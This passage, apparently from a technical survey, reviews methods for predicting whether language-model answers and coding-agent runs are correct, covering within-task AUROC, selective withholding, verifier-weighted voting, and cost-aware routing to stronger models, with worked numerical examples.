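Task difficulty can't easily explain these correlations, because the agents attempted almost exactly the same tasks. But each correlation rests on only 19 agents, and differences in ability between their models could explain it. For example, Claude 3 Opus, an old and weak model by current standards, started editing immediately on every task, while OpenHands with Claude 4 Sonnet waited until about the tenth step, whether the task was simple or complex. An agent based on the Doubao model was also an exception to the link between testing and success, as it solved 78% of the tasks while spending only 0.1% of its steps on checks.

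Mehtiyev and Assunção suggest that a monitor could flag runs in which the agent edits too early. Their data don't show that this would work, because the correlations indicate which agents tend to succeed, while a monitor has to distinguish good runs from bad runs by the same agent.

### The same agent on the same task

*Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (Shi and Assunção, 2026) tests whether predictors use information about the run or only about the task and the model. The data are single attempts at SWE-bench Verified tasks by seven models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. A word-count classifier, applied after step 20 to the most recent eight steps, predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.62. Predicting failure from the share of 16 other models that failed the same task, with no information about the run, gave an AUROC of 0.92.

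In comparisons between different models' runs on the same task, the classifier's AUROC was 0.60, while using each model's overall failure rate as the predictor gave 0.72. The classifier's AUROC was 0.42, worse than guessing, when the weaker of two models succeeded and the stronger one failed. It had apparently learned to recognise signs of a weak model, even though its input did not include the models' names. Adding its score to task difficulty and model ability did not improve the prediction.

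Comparing repeated attempts by the same model at the same task rules out both explanations. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues trained classifiers on two large collections of such runs, using message length, repeated actions, error messages, tool choice and the words in the transcript.

| Turns observed | Llama 3 models, all runs | Llama 3 models, same model and task |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
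| 5 | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| 10 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| 20 | 0.75 | 0.65 |

For Qwen3-Coder-480B, a stronger model, the AUROC within tasks stayed between 0.49 and 0.50 through 20 turns, although it was 0.66 to 0.67 with all runs pooled. Different harnesses and tasks may explain some of the difference from Llama.

A Llama agent's behaviour becomes more informative as the run proceeds. The later rows of the table leave out runs that had already ended, but the trend also appeared when Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues followed the same 63,657 runs from the first turn to the tenth. In the Laguna and Qwen3.6 runs that Silva and colleagues collected, behaviour was nearly uninformative early on, and the classifier reached a within-task AUROC of 0.66 only when it saw the complete run.

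Failures also seem harder to recognise in stronger models. In a third collection, of 17 models on a mixture of coding and other tasks, the AUROC within tasks was 0.83 for the weakest model and 0.44 and 0.49 for the two strongest. The individual figures are imprecise because each model had only about 60 pairs of successful and failed runs on average, but the overall correlation between ability and AUROC was −0.66.

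## Choosing, withholding and routing answers

A developer can use a correctness prediction to withhold an answer that is probably wrong, to choose the best of several answers to one question, or to send a question to a stronger and more expensive model. The same score can work well for one of these uses and badly for another.

### Withholding doubtful answers

A developer can withhold answers by setting a threshold on the predictor's score and releasing only the answers that score at or above it. Coverage is the share of answers released, and risk is the share of released answers that are wrong. Raising the threshold lowers coverage and, if the predictor is better than chance, usually lowers risk.

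Suppose a model writes one program for each of ten tasks, and a predictor scores them as follows:

| Score | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | no |

Without a threshold, 7 of the 10 programs are correct, or 70%. With a threshold of 0.50, the developer releases 7 programs, of which 6 are correct. This raises accuracy to 86% at 70% coverage, but withholds 1 correct program. At the same coverage, a perfect predictor would reach 100% accuracy, and random scores would average 70%.

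The AUROC in this example is 16/21, or 0.76, but it doesn't show how many programs the developer can safely release. The wrong program at 0.80 matters far more than the one at 0.40, because it limits a developer who accepts no errors to releasing only three programs. When the permitted risk is low, performance depends mostly on how many wrong answers get very high scores.

Xiao and colleagues measured coverage at a risk of 5%, using Llama 3 70B's answers to MMLU exam questions. Their text reader trained on several models' answers raised coverage by 30.0 percentage points over Llama's own P(True), and by 10.8 points over a reader trained on one model. On a test set of about 3,500 questions, that means releasing roughly 1,050 and 380 more answers. The first gain is large partly because P(True) was a weak baseline for this model.

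A developer has to set the threshold on old questions and hope that the risk stays the same on new ones. The reader's probabilities were poorly calibrated on TriviaQA, so a threshold set on MMLU could have let through more errors than intended or withheld too many answers.

Kirin tested withholding on 614 answers to synthetic logic questions, using a probe that read the reasoning up to the final-answer line. At 70% coverage, 92.6% of the released answers were correct, compared with 88.4% when ranking the answers by length and token confidence. About 32 of the 430 released answers were wrong, instead of 50. Averaged over all coverage levels, the gain was 2.9 points (95% interval 1.4 to 4.6). The model had often stated its conclusion before the final line, but this does not matter for checking a finished answer. Some of the gain may come from recognising hard questions, because the baseline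 did not include the number of proof steps.

On logic and school arithmetic questions, Kirin's early probe, which reads only the first 48 tokens of the reasoning, did not help once several answers were complete. The baseline used the length, confidence and entropy of each finished answer, features of the question, and the share of the other samples that agreed. Adding the probe to this baseline changed the average risk over all levels of coverage by only 0.04 percentage points for both types of question, and both intervals included zero.

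The probe provided some information that agreement didn't. Among logic answers that matched every other readable sample, it separated correct from incorrect ones with an AUROC of 0.69. But only 36 of these 1,855 answers were wrong, so the probe could add little. An early probe is more useful when a decision has to be made before the run finishes, for example when a developer wants to stop it partway to save compute.

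### Choosing between answers to one question

A predictor with a high across-question AUROC can be poor at choosing between candidates because much of its score may describe the question. Write the score of answer $a$ to question $q$ as the sum of a part that depends only on the question and a part that depends on the answer:

$$s(q,a) = d(q) + e(q,a)$$

For two answers to the same question, the first part cancels:

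$$s(q,a_1) - s(q,a_2) = e(q,a_1) - e(q,a_2)$$

If $d$ accounts for most of the predictor's success, choosing an answer depends on the weak signal in $e$. $d$ is useful for deciding when to withhold an answer, because answers to hard questions are more often wrong.

A within-question predictor can improve the choice only when a model's answers to a question include both correct and wrong ones. Suppose a model writes two programs for each of 100 tasks. Both are correct on 50 tasks, both are wrong on 30, and one is correct on the other 20. A random choice gives a correct program on 60 tasks on average. A predictor with a within-question AUROC of 0.60 picks correctly on 12 of the 20 mixed tasks instead of 10, for a total of 62. A perfect predictor would get 70. The predictors that Campos and colleagues tested on new programming languages had within-question AUROCs of about 0.60, so one should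 expect a gain of a few percentage points.

Kirin used a probe to choose one of four finished answers to each logic question. The table shows the number of correct choices on questions that had both correct and incorrect answers. In the first set, he counted answers with no readable conclusion as incorrect. In the second, he sampled until every question had four answers with readable conclusions.

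| Answers | Questions | Random choice | Surface features | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some unreadable | 39 | 23.0 | 35 | 34 |
| All readable | 32 | 20.7 | 24 | 27 |

The probe clearly beat a random choice in both sets. But in the first set, surface features such as length and the presence of a final-answer line did just as well, because 34 of the 39 questions had an unreadable answer. On 26 questions, avoiding unreadable answers guaranteed a correct choice. In the second set, the probe was right on three more questions than the surface features, too few to show a real difference.

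### Weighting the votes

LiLaVe, short for Lightweight Latent Verifier, uses hidden states to improve majority voting. Piotrowski, Drzewakowski and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Lightweight Latent Verifiers for Efficient Meta-Generation Strategies* and tested it on mathematics, mainly with Llama 3.1 8B. A classifier made of decision trees scores each hidden state from the last 16 tokens at five layers (80 in total), and LiLaVe averages the scores.

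Suppose five samples give the answers 12, 12, 12, 9 and 9, with LiLaVe scores of 0.3, 0.2, 0.3, 0.9 and 0.8. Majority voting returns 12. Weighted voting adds up the scores for each answer and returns 9, which totals 1.7 against 0.8 for 12. Best-of-n selection returns the answer from the highest-scoring sample, which is also 9.

Piotrowski and colleagues compared these methods with up to 16 samples per question. Weighted voting was the most accurate on all four datasets. Its lead was largest on MATH. On two sets of school problems, the lead was small and shrank as the number of samples grew. Best-of-n was less accurate than even plain voting when there were many samples.

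More samples can hurt best-of-n because they give the verifier more chances to make a serious mistake. If each wrong answer independently has a 5% chance of scoring above every correct one, the chance that at least one does is about 10% with two wrong answers and 34% with eight. In a vote, one overrated answer usually can't outweigh several correct ones.

A developer who applies weighted voting to code has to decide which programs count as the same answer, either by running them or by asking a judge. LiLaVe was not tested on code.

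### Extra work only where the score is low

A developer can also save money by sampling again only when the first answer looks doubtful. Piotrowski and colleagues generated one answer, accepted it if LiLaVe's score was above a threshold, and otherwise sampled more answers and took a majority vote. When the total number of sampled answers was small, this was more accurate than dividing the same total evenly across all questions.

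LiLaVe's score can also determine when to ask the model to correct itself. Asking every time lowered accuracy by 15 to 30 points, probably in part because the prompt always told the model that its answer was wrong. Asking only when the score was low raised accuracy considerably on two datasets and slightly on the others. The best threshold ranged from 0.41 to 0.81 depending on the dataset, so a developer would need labelled examples of the task to set it.

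Stopping weak attempts early is harder. Kirin simulated it on 180 difficult logic questions, using six complete answers to each. He kept the two answers that a probe scored highest after their first 80 tokens, treated the other four as if the model had stopped writing them there, and used the same probe to choose between the remaining two. This answered 45.6% of the questions correctly, compared with 40.6% for finishing three answers and choosing one, but the interval for the difference ran from −2.2 to 12.2 points. In real use, the method would also generate slightly more tokens per question, 868 instead of 814.

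He also tried to use probes to change what the model writes, but none of his seven ways of finding a direction to add to the hidden states consistently produced more correct answers. The tests were small, but they are a reminder that a direction can predict correctness without causing it.

### Sending questions to a stronger model

Routing means choosing a model for each question, usually before any model has answered. The choice should depend on how much a more expensive model improves the chance of success for the extra money. Difficulty alone is a poor criterion, because even the strongest model may fail on the hardest questions.

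Lugoloobi and colleagues trained a probe for each model to predict its success from the prompt. Their router picks the model $i$ with the highest value of

$$\hat p_i(x) - \lambda \hat c_i$$

where $\hat p_i(x)$ is the predicted chance that the model answers question $x$ correctly, $\hat c_i$ is its average cost on a scale from 0 to 1, and $\lambda$ sets how much cost matters. Take a cheap model with a cost of 0.1, an expensive one with a cost of 1, and $\lambda = 0.2$:

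| Question | Cheap model, chance | Expensive model, chance | Cheap model, value | Expensive model, value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.77 |
| Medium | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.48 | 0.70 |
| Very hard | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.03 | −0.05 |

Only the medium question goes to the expensive model.

The experiment used two models with 7 billion parameters and GPT-OSS-20B at its three levels of reasoning effort. The chosen model answered each question five times, and the most common answer counted. These are the results for 5,000 MATH problems, with costs based on a provider's price list:

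| Strategy | Correct | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, medium effort | 91.4% | $11.78 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, high effort | 92.0% | $40.00 |
| Random choice of model | 88.7% | $15.76 |
| Router based on text embeddings | 92.0% | $38.60 |
| Probe router, λ = 0.10 | 92.1% | $12.56 |
| Probe router, λ = 0 | 93.1% | $26.18 |
| Perfect choice of model | 95.7% | $6.44 |

The probe router from Lugoloobi and colleagues matched the accuracy of the high-effort setting at 69% lower cost. But using medium effort for every problem costs even less and is only 0.7 points less accurate, a difference of about 35 problems. The result at $\lambda = 0$ is a better argument for the router, because there it was more accurate than any single model and still cost a third less than high effort. In a simpler test with two models, a probe on the cheaper one determined when to use GPT-OSS at medium effort. This matched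 the accuracy of always using medium effort and cost 17% less.

The router got 28 of the 30 AIME 2025 problems right, the same number as high effort, for $1.13 instead of $1.74. With so few problems, luck may have played a large part. Routing had no advantage on GSM8K, where one of the 7-billion-parameter models got 94.5% right for $0.43 and the router cost $0.47 for the same accuracy.

Agreement between samples is a poor basis for this kind of routing, because every model has to answer before the router can choose. When Lugoloobi and colleagues tried it on MATH, it reached 92.4% accuracy but cost $77.88.

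The routing tests did not include coding problems or a router based on word counts. On the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench, probes for GPT-OSS-20B predicted success only slightly better than word counts did, so a router based on word counts might do nearly as well there as one based on probes.

Kirin tried a form of routing within a single model that can run its layers up to four times per token. He used a probe on the prompt to decide which questions should get more passes. A second pass raised the share of questions solved from 38% to 84%. But in a test on 50 questions, the probe's choices did no better than assigning the same numbers of passes at random.

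### What each predictor costs

Probes take little compute only if the hidden states are already available. Given those states, LiLaVe scored 1,319 answers in about 3.4 seconds on a laptop's processor. A verifier built on an 8-billion-parameter language model took nearly 20 minutes on a graphics processor to score the same answers from their text. LiLaVe was therefore about 350 times faster, but Piotrowski and colleagues point out that the speed-up is at most a factor of two when the time spent generating the answers is included. Saving hidden states during generation can also slow the model down considerably.

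The text verifier in that comparison was unusually slow, at about 0.9 seconds per answer. Xiao and colleagues built a reader of the same size that took about 0.125 seconds, although on different answers and probably different hardware.

| Predictor | Extra work for one answer | Access needed | Labelled answers for training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | Milliseconds if the hidden states are saved, otherwise one pass of the model over the text | Hidden states | Yes |
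| Text reader | One pass of a second model, about 0.1 to 1 second | Text of the question and answer | Yes |
| Ten samples and a judge | Ten more answers and 10 to 55 judgments | Ability to sample again | No |
| Ten samples and execution | Ten more answers and up to thousands of short runs | Ability to sample again, a sandbox and test inputs | No |

Sampling is usually the largest expense. In the tests by Bouchard and colleagues, ten extra GPT-4o samples for a database query cost 41 cents, and the judgments cost at most 1.6 cents. When the model being sampled is very cheap, judging can cost more than sampling. Ten Python programs from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite cost half a cent, while judging them cost one to five cents.

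Probes and text readers avoid this extra work but need labelled answers, which should come from similar tasks. LiLaVe used 1,000 questions per dataset, with five answers to each, and Xiao and colleagues used about 10,000 labelled answers from each of eight models. When Piotrowski and colleagues trained LiLaVe on MATH and tested it on simple linear equations, its AUROC was 0.53, compared with 0.93 when the training data were also equations.

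Users of a closed model can instead probe an open model that reads the answers, as Wiryadi did to detect security flaws. Piotrowski and colleagues compared this with probing the model that wrote the answers, Phi-3.5-mini. On five datasets, probing Llama 3.1 8B's hidden states gave an AUROC between 0.02 lower and 0.04 higher than probing Phi's own. Probing a separate model this way requires the same access as a text reader and a similar amount of computation.

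Bouchard and colleagues recommend running a program rather than using a judge when a developer has good tests and a reliable environment. The developer can still use a judge when the program depends on a private database or on software they can't install in a sandbox.
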